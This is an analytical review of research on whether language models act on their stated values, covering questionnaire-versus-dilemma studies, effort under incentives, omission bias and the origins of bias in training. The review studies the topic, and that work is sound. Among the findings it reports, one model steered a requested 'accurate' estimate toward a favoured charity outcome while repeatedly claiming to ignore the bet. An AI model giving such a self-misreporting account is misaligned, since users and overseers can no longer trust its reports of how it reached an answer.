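A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the two tasks mismatched in 1,144 cases. Together with its score, this implies that both answers favoured the value in about 5,500 cases and both went against it in about 740, so they matched 85% of the time. If the answers to the two tasks had been unrelated, but each task had kept the same share of favourable answers, they would have matched about 71% of the time.

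GPT-3.5-turbo scored low almost entirely because, even after disagreeing with a value, it chose the action that expressed that value about 90% of the time. Perhaps those actions sounded more positive.

Some mismatches may come from the materials rather than the models. A language model wrote the actions, and human annotators judged 88% of a sample to be correct. If that rate holds for the whole set, nearly a quarter of the comparisons included at least one doubtful action. In one published mismatch, a model disagreed with social power at work in India but then picked an action that many people who dislike domineering bosses would also pick: making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and keeping people to deadlines.

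### A questionnaire and everyday dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same two tests to models and people. They used ten models, five American and five Chinese, and enrolled 55 people born and living in the United States. Of these people, 47 passed the attention checks.

The first test was a standard questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people. Respondents rated how much each description was like them, which gave a score for each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. The second test used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, two language models wrote responses that were each meant to express one value. Every question offered four of these responses, each for a different value.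 Nine of the ten models tested answered all 15,000 questions and the tenth answered a sample, while each person answered about 107.

Each respondent then had two figures for each of the ten values: a questionnaire score and how often they had chosen that value. The two correlated at an average of 0.32 for the models and at 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models and people have a gap between knowing their values and acting on them.

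The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means very little. A correlation of 0.41 based on only ten values has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models doesn't help much, because their answers were so similar.

It is also doubtful that the choices mainly reflect values. In one question, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much the child will enjoy a bouncy castle, or remind the other parent of the family's traditions. Someone who cares a lot about tradition could easily think the meeting is the best idea. If the options based on some values tend to be more practical, respondents will choose those options more often, whatever they said in the questionnaire.

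The results fit this explanation. Google's Gemini gave unusual answers to the questionnaire, with an average correlation of only 0.70 with the other models, but its choices in the dilemmas were almost identical to theirs. All the models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, and the models' average choices correlated with people's at 0.99.

Individual people differed much more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. This variation is partly real and partly chance. If someone chooses a value 10% of the time over 107 questions, that rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, whereas most of the models answered 15,000 questions under five versions of the instructions. People who saw the same dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

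For models, the questionnaire may be a weaker measure than the dilemmas. Rewording the instructions changed models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average but their choices in the dilemmas by only 2.5%. One version asked the model to answer based on how it usually responds to users, while another asked it to answer like an individual reflecting on their inner state. These versions ask different questions, and it isn't obvious which answers a model's advice should match.

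In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told four of the models which value to follow. When the models only had to identify the response that best expressed the value, they were right 88.7% of the time, close to the 91.3% that human experts scored on a sample. They did slightly worse when they had to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to act on values that the models can recognise. But people who care strongly about achievement don't choose it in every dilemma, so a model that imitated them well would also lose some accuracy.

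### When both questions are about the same thing

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares even less similar questions. The 24 models tested rated their altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average, which the paper converts to 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. There is no reason to expect a model with that rating to be altruistic in 77.5% of its choices. The models were also choosing what to advise a friend, such as whether to wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger, and advising a friend to wait isn't selfish. The correlation between self-ratings and choices, which doesn't require the two scales to match, was 0.36, but with 24 models the true figure could be anything from zero to about 0.66.

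Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about a general principle and then had them choose in specific cases. Between the general and specific questions, the share of answers that followed a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these changes are reasonable. One general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and in the specific case the model had to play Peter and choose between two women. The first was about what most people do and the second was about a preference, so the answers need not match. Another pair of questions was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should hit two people to avoid hitting five. Someone could say yes to the first and no to the second, just as some people accept paying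 for kidneys only if it saves enough lives.

According to Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle, stated preferences should predict choices much better when both are about the same thing. This seems to hold for models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles. In separate conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree asked the model to choose between two of the activities at random. The models tended to pick activities they had rated highly, whereas random choices would have been unrelated to the ratings. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was about 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It vanished when the models could use a coin-flipping tool. The ratings may partly reflect what the models judge to be good for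 the user, since ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted the choices almost as well.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found that models' answers matched their choices fairly well. They ranked outcomes by having models choose between pairs, then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

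Preferences carry over less well to games with other players. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used three games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how models played, although a description of a model's behaviour fitted to one game did help predict its play in the others. A player's move in such a game depends on what it expects the others to do as well as on what it values, so someone who cares about the group may still contribute nothing if she thinks nobody else will.

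### Does reasoning close the gap?

People sometimes act against their values because they haven't stopped to think. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether reasoning first brings models' advice closer to their stated values. The researchers collected 4,941 dilemmas that someone might want advice on. For each dilemma, they asked the model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. Separately, they had it write the advice, either straight away or after reasoning in four steps. They then used another model to assess which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

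The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 of the dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning slightly lowered the match in three of the four models. Even when the models gave advice without reasoning first, the match was only about a fifth to a quarter of the way from random to perfect.

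GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, but it might also be good judgment. A person giving advice about a new job can consider whether it would bring more status, decide that status matters little in this case, and not mention it. The prompts defined the ten values but let the model choose which to express. The scoring also counts silence about a value as neutrality, so when the model lists many values to encourage, its practical advice will often fail to match the list.

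Revising GPT-4o's advice brought it closer to the model's stated values than revising its reasoning did. A system of models compared the advice with the stated values and rewrote the advice where they differed, which raised the match from 0.45 to 0.54 after one revision and 0.58 after two. When the system revised the reasoning instead, the match stayed at 0.43 after one revision and reached only 0.44 after two. The system used the same kind of automatic judge as the final scoring, so some improvement was to be expected. But people who compared unlabelled pairs also thought the rewritten advice fitted the stated values better, in 68% of the pairs where they had a preference. The original mismatch therefore can't be explained by the stated values being impossible to express in advice.

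### Working harder for a favoured outcome

A stronger test of whether a model favours an outcome is whether it does better work when the outcome depends on that work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved, of animals or of people of a given religion or nationality, and others were government policies. The researchers fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

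They then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without knowing the outcomes at stake. The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts in the same way.

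| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome as reward | Disfavoured outcome as reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as reward | No reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

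The appeal to make an effort shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell. For example, it made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while a favoured outcome added fewer than 2. Any effect of favoured outcomes is probably small, since the confidence interval ends 3.6 points above an even split, compared with nearly 27 points for the appeal. A larger difference between the two outcomes didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

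This seems to violate the support rule, because a better entry makes the favoured outcome more likely and writing well takes a model little effort. But nobody asked the models whether they believed that the sponsor existed, and a model that thought the competition was fictional would have had no reason to write better for one outcome than another. The models did write worse when winning would have funded something harmful, which is slight evidence against this explanation. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harmful requests, and that training may affect their answers whether or not the harm is real.

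A model might also do equally good work for any acceptable reward, as a conscientious translator would whichever charity received her fee. The lower-ranked outcomes were often good in themselves, so a model that ranks saving a thousand people above saving ten still has reason to write well when the reward is saving ten. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models did no better for highly ranked outcomes than when the prompt mentioned no outcome at all.

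None of this quite shows a model favouring an outcome but opposing the means to it, because the models never opposed writing well. A person who behaved this way might be weak-willed, or might have chosen one outcome over the other without caring much about either.

Betley and colleagues found that models made more attempts to send money to recipients they liked more. The researchers told three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted each model's attempts before it gave up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between this rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance, and the researchers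 describe the experiment as exploratory.

The two results may be compatible. After each error, the model has to decide whether to try again, so a slight preference has many chances to affect the outcome. Writing quality involves no such decision. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Reluctance could also explain part of the bitcoin result. GPT-5.5 refused outright in 16 of 50 attempts to make it pay the Chinese Communist Party, and whatever made it refuse may also have made it give up sooner in the other 34. Betley and colleagues also used more capable models than Zhou and Ackerman, who left out the newest ones because of their cost.

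Models can even act to bring about an outcome they favour while denying that they are doing so. Betley and colleagues asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. Claude started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet.

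### Valuing the steps towards an outcome

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value a situation according to where it is likely to lead. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes, and assigned a probability to each path between them. Suppose a model values the good outcome at 10 and the bad one at 0. If it cares only about the outcomes, it should value a starting situation with a 70% chance of the good outcome at 7, and one with a 20% chance at 2. The researchers found that larger models' preferences followed this pattern more closely. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so their method could not simply fit any set of preferences. Larger models seem to favour situations that make their favoured outcomes more likely, which is the part of the support rule that deals with expected benefits. The researchers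 did not test whether a model would support a policy with serious drawbacks.

### Neutral answers and irrelevant options

Huang, Shen, Zhou and their colleagues all measured choices by requiring models to pick one of the options offered. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind the Gap* whether this requirement affects how well models' stated values match their choices. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. In some versions, the models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

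Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about values improved the match between models' stated values and their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

The improvement makes sense because a model that has to choose between truthfulness and privacy in the abstract may pick one almost arbitrarily, and we have no reason to expect an arbitrary answer to predict anything. When the model can answer "it depends", the ranking uses only the comparisons in which it has a clear preference. The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of these questions.

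The correlation collapses more because of how it was calculated than because of the models' values. The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings. If a model stays neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain from which to rank 16 values, and the ranking will be mostly noise. A correlation near zero in these conditions is not evidence that a model acts against its values. A model that answers "it depends" and then favours truthfulness in one dilemma and privacy in another is consistent, although a forced-choice study could record a mismatch.

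Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of the values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the match between the models' rankings and their choices, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

Even when models are forced to choose, irrelevant details can affect their answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were worse in every respect. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that nobody should want, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another.

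This matters only when a choice is close. A language model gives each possible answer a score, and at a standard setting

log-odds of choosing A over B = score of A − score of B

Suppose that listing A second lowers its score by 1. If A was ahead by 3, the probability of choosing it falls from 95% to 88%. If A was ahead by only 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38% and the preference reverses. Researchers who record only the more common answer would see no change in the first case and a contradiction in the second, although the order of the options had the same effect on the scores in both.

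### Human experiments that researchers could repeat with models

None of these studies tests models for solution aversion, principle-implementation gaps, or reversals between choices and prices. Zhou and Ackerman had models rank policies, but did not ask them about the goals those policies serve or whether they expected the policies to work. Buchanan and Foster studied choices between investments, but did not ask what a model would pay for each.

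The human experiments could be run on language models with few changes. Researchers could test for solution aversion by repeating Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, varying the proposed remedy between conversations. They could test for a choice-price reversal by using both versions of the road-safety question. Tversky and his colleagues had to ask different people each version, but a model can answer both without remembering its first answer. The topics and numbers would need to be new, though, because the original experiments are probably in the models' training data.

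## Are the models' gaps inherited from human text?

A language model that favours a goal but opposes the means to it may have learned to do so from text by people who do the same. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) take this view of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from good reasoning, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good, and researchers have found the same preference in models. Dentella and colleagues think that word patterns reflect such biases, so a model that learns the patterns also learns the biases. Their article is a comment and includes no experiment.

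Applied to a means-ends gap, the argument goes as follows:

1. Human text contains the gap.
2. A model that learns to predict this text reproduces the gap.
3. Finetuning leaves the gap in place.
4. The model's gap is the same phenomenon as the human one.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If finetuning creates the gap, for example, it comes from how companies train their assistants, regardless of what is in the pretraining text. Researchers have hardly tested models for means-ends gaps, so most of the evidence is about other biases.

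### Does human text contain the gap?

Text records what people say more than what they do. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using models to simulate people in social science, makes this point about internet text. This matters little when both halves of a gap are opinions, because people can write down both. For example, a commuter may complain online about traffic and then about a toll meant to reduce it. People tell pollsters such things, so they presumably write them too. However, people who write about tolls may have thought about them more than the average poll respondent, and their views may be more consistent.

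Gaps between words and deeds are harder to learn from text. A model could learn from letters like the ones LaPiere's innkeepers sent, but we know what happened at their front desks only because LaPiere wrote about it. Diaries, news reports and psychology papers describe a lot of behaviour, but descriptions of hypocrisy are usually critical, so a model that learns from them might become better at spotting hypocrisy rather than more hypocritical.

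A model can also have a gap that few writers have, because it learns from all of them at once. Suppose that 100 people write about traffic:

| | Support the toll | Oppose the toll |
|---|---|---|
| Want less traffic | 40 | 20 |
| Don't mind the traffic | 0 | 40 |

Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 60 want less traffic and 60 oppose the toll, but only 20 do both. A model that always gives the most common answer to each question will always say that it wants less traffic and opposes the toll. Poll totals can similarly mislead researchers about individuals, but here the model presents the two majority answers as the views of a single respondent.

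Assistants often give nearly uniform answers. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and tries to pick exactly one less than the other player. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. So a strong gap in a model would not show that the gap is common in human text or in people.

### Do models copy the biases they read about?

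Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily two models, GPT-4o and Qwen, copy people. They told the models about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they also told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a guaranteed payment in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

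When the certain payment was 10, the same value as the lottery, the models in 37.5% of runs took it only if it was in the currency that people liked. When the payment was 5, they still did so in 17% of runs. The models therefore copied people's preference less often when doing so meant accepting half the lottery's value.

In a second experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. If the currencies are worth the same, anyone would take the 12, so this is no evidence that people like Tenits better. The models copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's explanations show that it wrongly inferred a preference for Tenits in every run.

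Yechiam and Tarabeih then studied *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They gave the models a description of an experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, then asked the models to accept or reject the same coin tosses, such as one that would win $6 or lose $5. The models copied whichever tendency the description reported, whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

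In the last study, the models read abstracts of real scientific reviews that described loss aversion as a bias. One abstract put people's loss aversion at 1.96, meaning that losses counted almost twice as much as gains, and GPT-4o's choices after reading it implied a figure of 1.79. Another abstract put it at 1.07, and GPT-4o's figure was 1.04. Qwen's figures differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. The models evidently copied the behaviour even though the abstracts called it a bias.

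All of this text was in the prompt, though, while the inheritance argument is about text in the training data. A model processes the whole prompt when it answers a question, but an article in the training data is one of a vast number, and others may contradict it. In the study with the abstracts, some of the copying also came from following instructions, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. Both models were also finetuned assistants, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

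One of the results even counts against a simple version of the second premise. GPT-4o's loss aversion was only 1.09 when it read no abstract. Loss aversion is among the best-known ideas in behavioural economics, so the training data almost certainly included a lot about it. If reading about it in training had the same effect as reading about it in a prompt, GPT-4o should have been more loss averse even without an abstract. Perhaps earlier training did make it more loss averse, and finetuning then removed the bias.

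Base models are a better test of whether the gaps are inherited, but the evidence from them is limited. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without any finetuning are biased towards options that did well compared with their alternatives, sometimes over options that pay more.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports scores for two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on three measures of bias. Five of the six scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the models also scored only 28.6% and 23.0% on a four-option test of general knowledge, where guessing would get about 25%. A model that can't answer the questions will look unbiased whatever it learned from human text.

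### A model that learned only arithmetic

A model might also resemble people without having learned from their opinions. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small language model only on a million sums. The sums were of the kind needed to work out the average value of a gamble, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In the main version, small amounts of money were much more common than large ones, as in real bank accounts, and the probabilities followed the pattern of English phrases for how likely things are.

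The researchers then gave the model gambles from earlier experiments, written as sums, and recorded its internal numbers for each one. They used a regression on these numbers to predict how often people had chosen each gamble. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained in two datasets.

| Method | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model | 70.8% | 65.5% |
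| Arithmetic model trained on sums without answers and with random signs | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Internal numbers of Llama 3, a large general model | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| Prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of risky choice | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Average value of each gamble | 31.6% | 43.9% |

The arithmetic model did better than a general model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The arithmetic model's internal numbers also showed some typical human distortions, such as being more spread out for losses than for gains, which resembles loss aversion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such biases in language models may come from the training task and from how models handle numbers, even without human language.

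This is a real alternative for biases about risk, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The arithmetic model never chose a gamble, and the regression had learned from people's choices which of the model's internal numbers to use. Information that a researcher can extract from a model may have little effect on what the model does. For example, Llama 3's internal numbers explained 66.2% of the variation in the larger dataset, but its own choices between the gambles explained only 14.2%.

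The scrambled sums are also a problem for the theory. A model trained without any correct answers still explained 61.4% in the larger dataset, more than prospect theory did, so much of the success there can't come from learning to calculate. Scrambling lowered the figure far more in the smaller dataset. The main version did have some human influence, because the researchers took the frequencies of its numbers from people's language and spending, but removing this influence made little difference. A version with evenly spread numbers explained 69.3% and 63.2%.

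The arithmetic route might explain choice-price reversals in models, because those depend on how someone combines odds and prizes. It can't explain why a model would praise racial equality but oppose open housing laws, because the model has to learn what both of those are from text.

### Swapping the finetuning data

The experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* is the most direct test of whether biases come from pretraining or finetuning. It went as follows:

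1. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because the data for both stages of their training are public. Developers had originally finetuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.
2. They finetuned each base model on both datasets, which gave four combinations.
3. They trained each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which determines things such as the order of the examples. This showed how much the results vary by chance.
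4. They scored every model on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of some equipment a manager should allocate to a project, and in one version first asked whether it should be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the model shifted in the same direction as people do.
5. They compared the models' lists of 32 scores to see whether models were more alike if they shared a base model or if they shared finetuning data.

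Here are the average scores on three of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: the wording changes the answer | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias: judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Status quo bias: preferring things as they are | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

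Framing and belief bias depended almost entirely on the base model. Status quo bias, the closest of the three to opposing a new policy, followed no clear pattern.

To summarise all 32 biases, the researchers used the *silhouette score*. For each model, it compares the average distance to models in the same group (a) with the average distance to models in the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

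The score is then averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 if models are no closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, which was statistically significant. Grouping by finetuning data gave 0.028, which was not significant and not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

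The base model clearly mattered more than the finetuning data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base model were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different ones were 1.33 apart. Sharing a base model therefore brought models only 11% closer, and sharing finetuning data brought them 4% closer. Most of the distance between models had other sources, and chance was a large one. The three runs of T5 with Flan, for example, scored −0.08, −0.04 and 0.67 on favouring one's own group. When the researchers compared models scenario by scenario instead of bias by bias, the finetuning data did have a significant effect, but it was still smaller than the base model's (0.034 against 0.066).

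The experiment may also understate what finetuning can do. To save money, the researchers adjusted only part of each model and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their Flan-finetuned versions of T5 averaged 0.11 on framing. The original Flan-finetuned T5 scored 0.44, higher than the original finetuned OLMo's 0.35. The large difference in framing between the two families therefore disappears with full finetuning.

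Even if pretraining matters most, human text may not be responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in what they read. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six fully finetuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more similar in design. This makes design a less likely explanation but does not show what in the text, if anything, caused the biases.

The belief bias scores are a particular problem for the inheritance argument. They are some of the best evidence that a base model's tendencies survive a change of finetuning data, but OLMo's scores are negative, so the tendency it got from pretraining was the reverse of the human bias.

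The method also detects only differences between models. If human text gave OLMo and T5 exactly the same bias, that bias would not help to separate them, so it would not show up in the silhouette score. The same goes for any bias that both finetuning datasets add. The experiment therefore can't rule out that finetuning creates a bias in nearly every assistant.

### Omission bias in models

There is some evidence that finetuning does this. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three biases were stronger in models with instruction tuning, including GPT-4. These were belief bias; the certainty effect, which is preferring a sure gain to an uncertain one with a higher average value; and the decoy effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

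This could be because finetuning creates the biases, or because a model has to be able to answer questions before its biases can be seen. The later experiment with swapped data partly supports the second explanation, since OLMo and T5 kept their opposite tendencies on belief bias whichever dataset they were finetuned on.

Omission bias looks more like a product of finetuning. In the first experiment of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. They did so again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, where people showed no such bias. Dolan (2025) describes the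 experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

The models also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite. This tendency can be mistaken for omission bias. Suppose a model favours neither acting nor doing nothing, but answers "no" 70% of the time. When asked "Should I act?", it will advise against acting 70% of the time, but when asked "Should I do nothing?", it will advise acting 70% of the time. Researchers have to average the answers to both questions to see that the model is neutral. Cheung and colleagues varied the wording in this way and still found omission bias.

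To find out where the biases came from, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1:

| Version | Training after pretraining | Strong omission bias and bias towards "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | No |
| Chat model | Finetuning to be a good assistant | Yes |
| Centaur | Finetuning on people's answers in psychology experiments | No |

All three versions were pretrained on human text, but only the chat model had the biases. The base model's result is weak evidence on its own, since the model may just have been bad at answering questions. Centaur's result is more useful because finetuning had taught it to answer questions like a participant in an experiment. This suggests that something about training a chatbot in particular causes the biases. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and people often show omission bias, so a perfect imitation of people should probably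 have shown some too.

Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training models on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. This might happen because people who rate a chatbot's answers see one at a time, and advice not to intervene usually sounds careful. If raters preferred the cautious answer, say, 60% of the time, and training rewarded the model for whichever answer they usually preferred, the model might learn to give the cautious answer nearly every time. The bias would then come from people's judgments of the model rather than from the pretraining text, and training would have made it much stronger.

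The bias towards "no" is even harder to attribute to human text. Cheung told 404 Media that it is "not something that's shown in humans". The bias also varies a lot between more recent models. Huang (2026; not the Huang who gave models and people the same questionnaire) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, over a million times in all, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A model that keeps answering "no" might favour the word itself, the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these three possibilities by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

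If human text were the main cause of the models' biases, we would expect those biases to be more alike, since the models presumably learned from much of the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had the largest bias on the usual test, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 a preference for the last option. It had no clear tendency to reject proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the usual test, but with neutral labels it had a strong tendency (0.42) to agree with what the question proposed.

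When the models instead wrote their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the classified decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options. So the models do seem to have fairly stable views about the dilemmas, and researchers could use free-text answers to check whether a means-ends gap is just a preference for saying "no" to policies.

Finetuning can also shrink a gap. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, used an experiment in which 929 people imagined being attackers, estimated how likely each of two targets was to have new security measures, and then chose which to attack, if either. GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the target it had just rated as more likely to be protected. After finetuning on the answers of about 30 people, it did so much less often.

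An attacker normally wants the less protected target, so GPT-4.1 probably didn't learn this behaviour from people. Perhaps it named whichever target it had given the higher number. Either way, a small amount of human data changed the gap considerably, which makes it hard to claim that finetuning generally leaves gaps in place.

The results of the experiments on swapped data and on omission bias may both be correct. Itzhak and colleagues did not test omission bias, and they trained their models only on example answers, whereas companies also train their assistants on feedback. Training on ordinary example answers may leave a base model's tendencies mostly unchanged, while heavy training to be a careful assistant may add new ones. If so, the third premise could hold for one bias but not another, and researchers would have to test means-ends gaps separately.

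### The same answer for different reasons

Even if a model has a gap the same size as people's, and had it before finetuning, the cause could be different. Anthis and colleagues describe research on small models that learned to do a kind of addition using trigonometry. The models gave the same answers as a person would, but used a method that no person uses.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests models against a theory of how context affects people's shopping. A shopper in a farm shop may think of jam as a treat, while one in a convenience store may think of it as a staple. According to the theory, the first shopper pays more attention to quality and less to price, and is therefore more likely to buy the expensive jar.

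The researchers had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. The prompt presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical task, using one of five kinds of cue, such as whether the buyer was upgrading a product or replacing it. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it.

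Up to this point, the models had behaved like people. Sun and colleagues then varied the price and quality of the premium version to find out how much each mattered to the models. They could do this for ten of the models, which gave 50 combinations of model and cue. The table compares the results with what we would expect if each effect were equally likely to go in either direction.

| When the purchase was a pleasure | Combinations | Expected by chance |
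|---|---|---|
| Price mattered less and quality mattered more, as in people | 26% | 25% |
| Only one of these changes occurred | 62% | 50% |
| Price mattered more and quality mattered less | 12% | 25% |

Overall, only 57% of the changes went in the same direction as people's. All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality throughout, so their choices were not erratic. The models shifted towards the premium version as people do, but mostly without the change in priorities that is supposed to explain the shift in people.

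The comparison has a weakness because the researchers took the human pattern from the theory and earlier studies instead of giving people the same questions. If the theory is wrong about people, the models may resemble them more than it seems. But the experiment is a good example of how to test the fourth premise. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that models' and people's average choices matched closely, but that could not show whether their reasons matched too.

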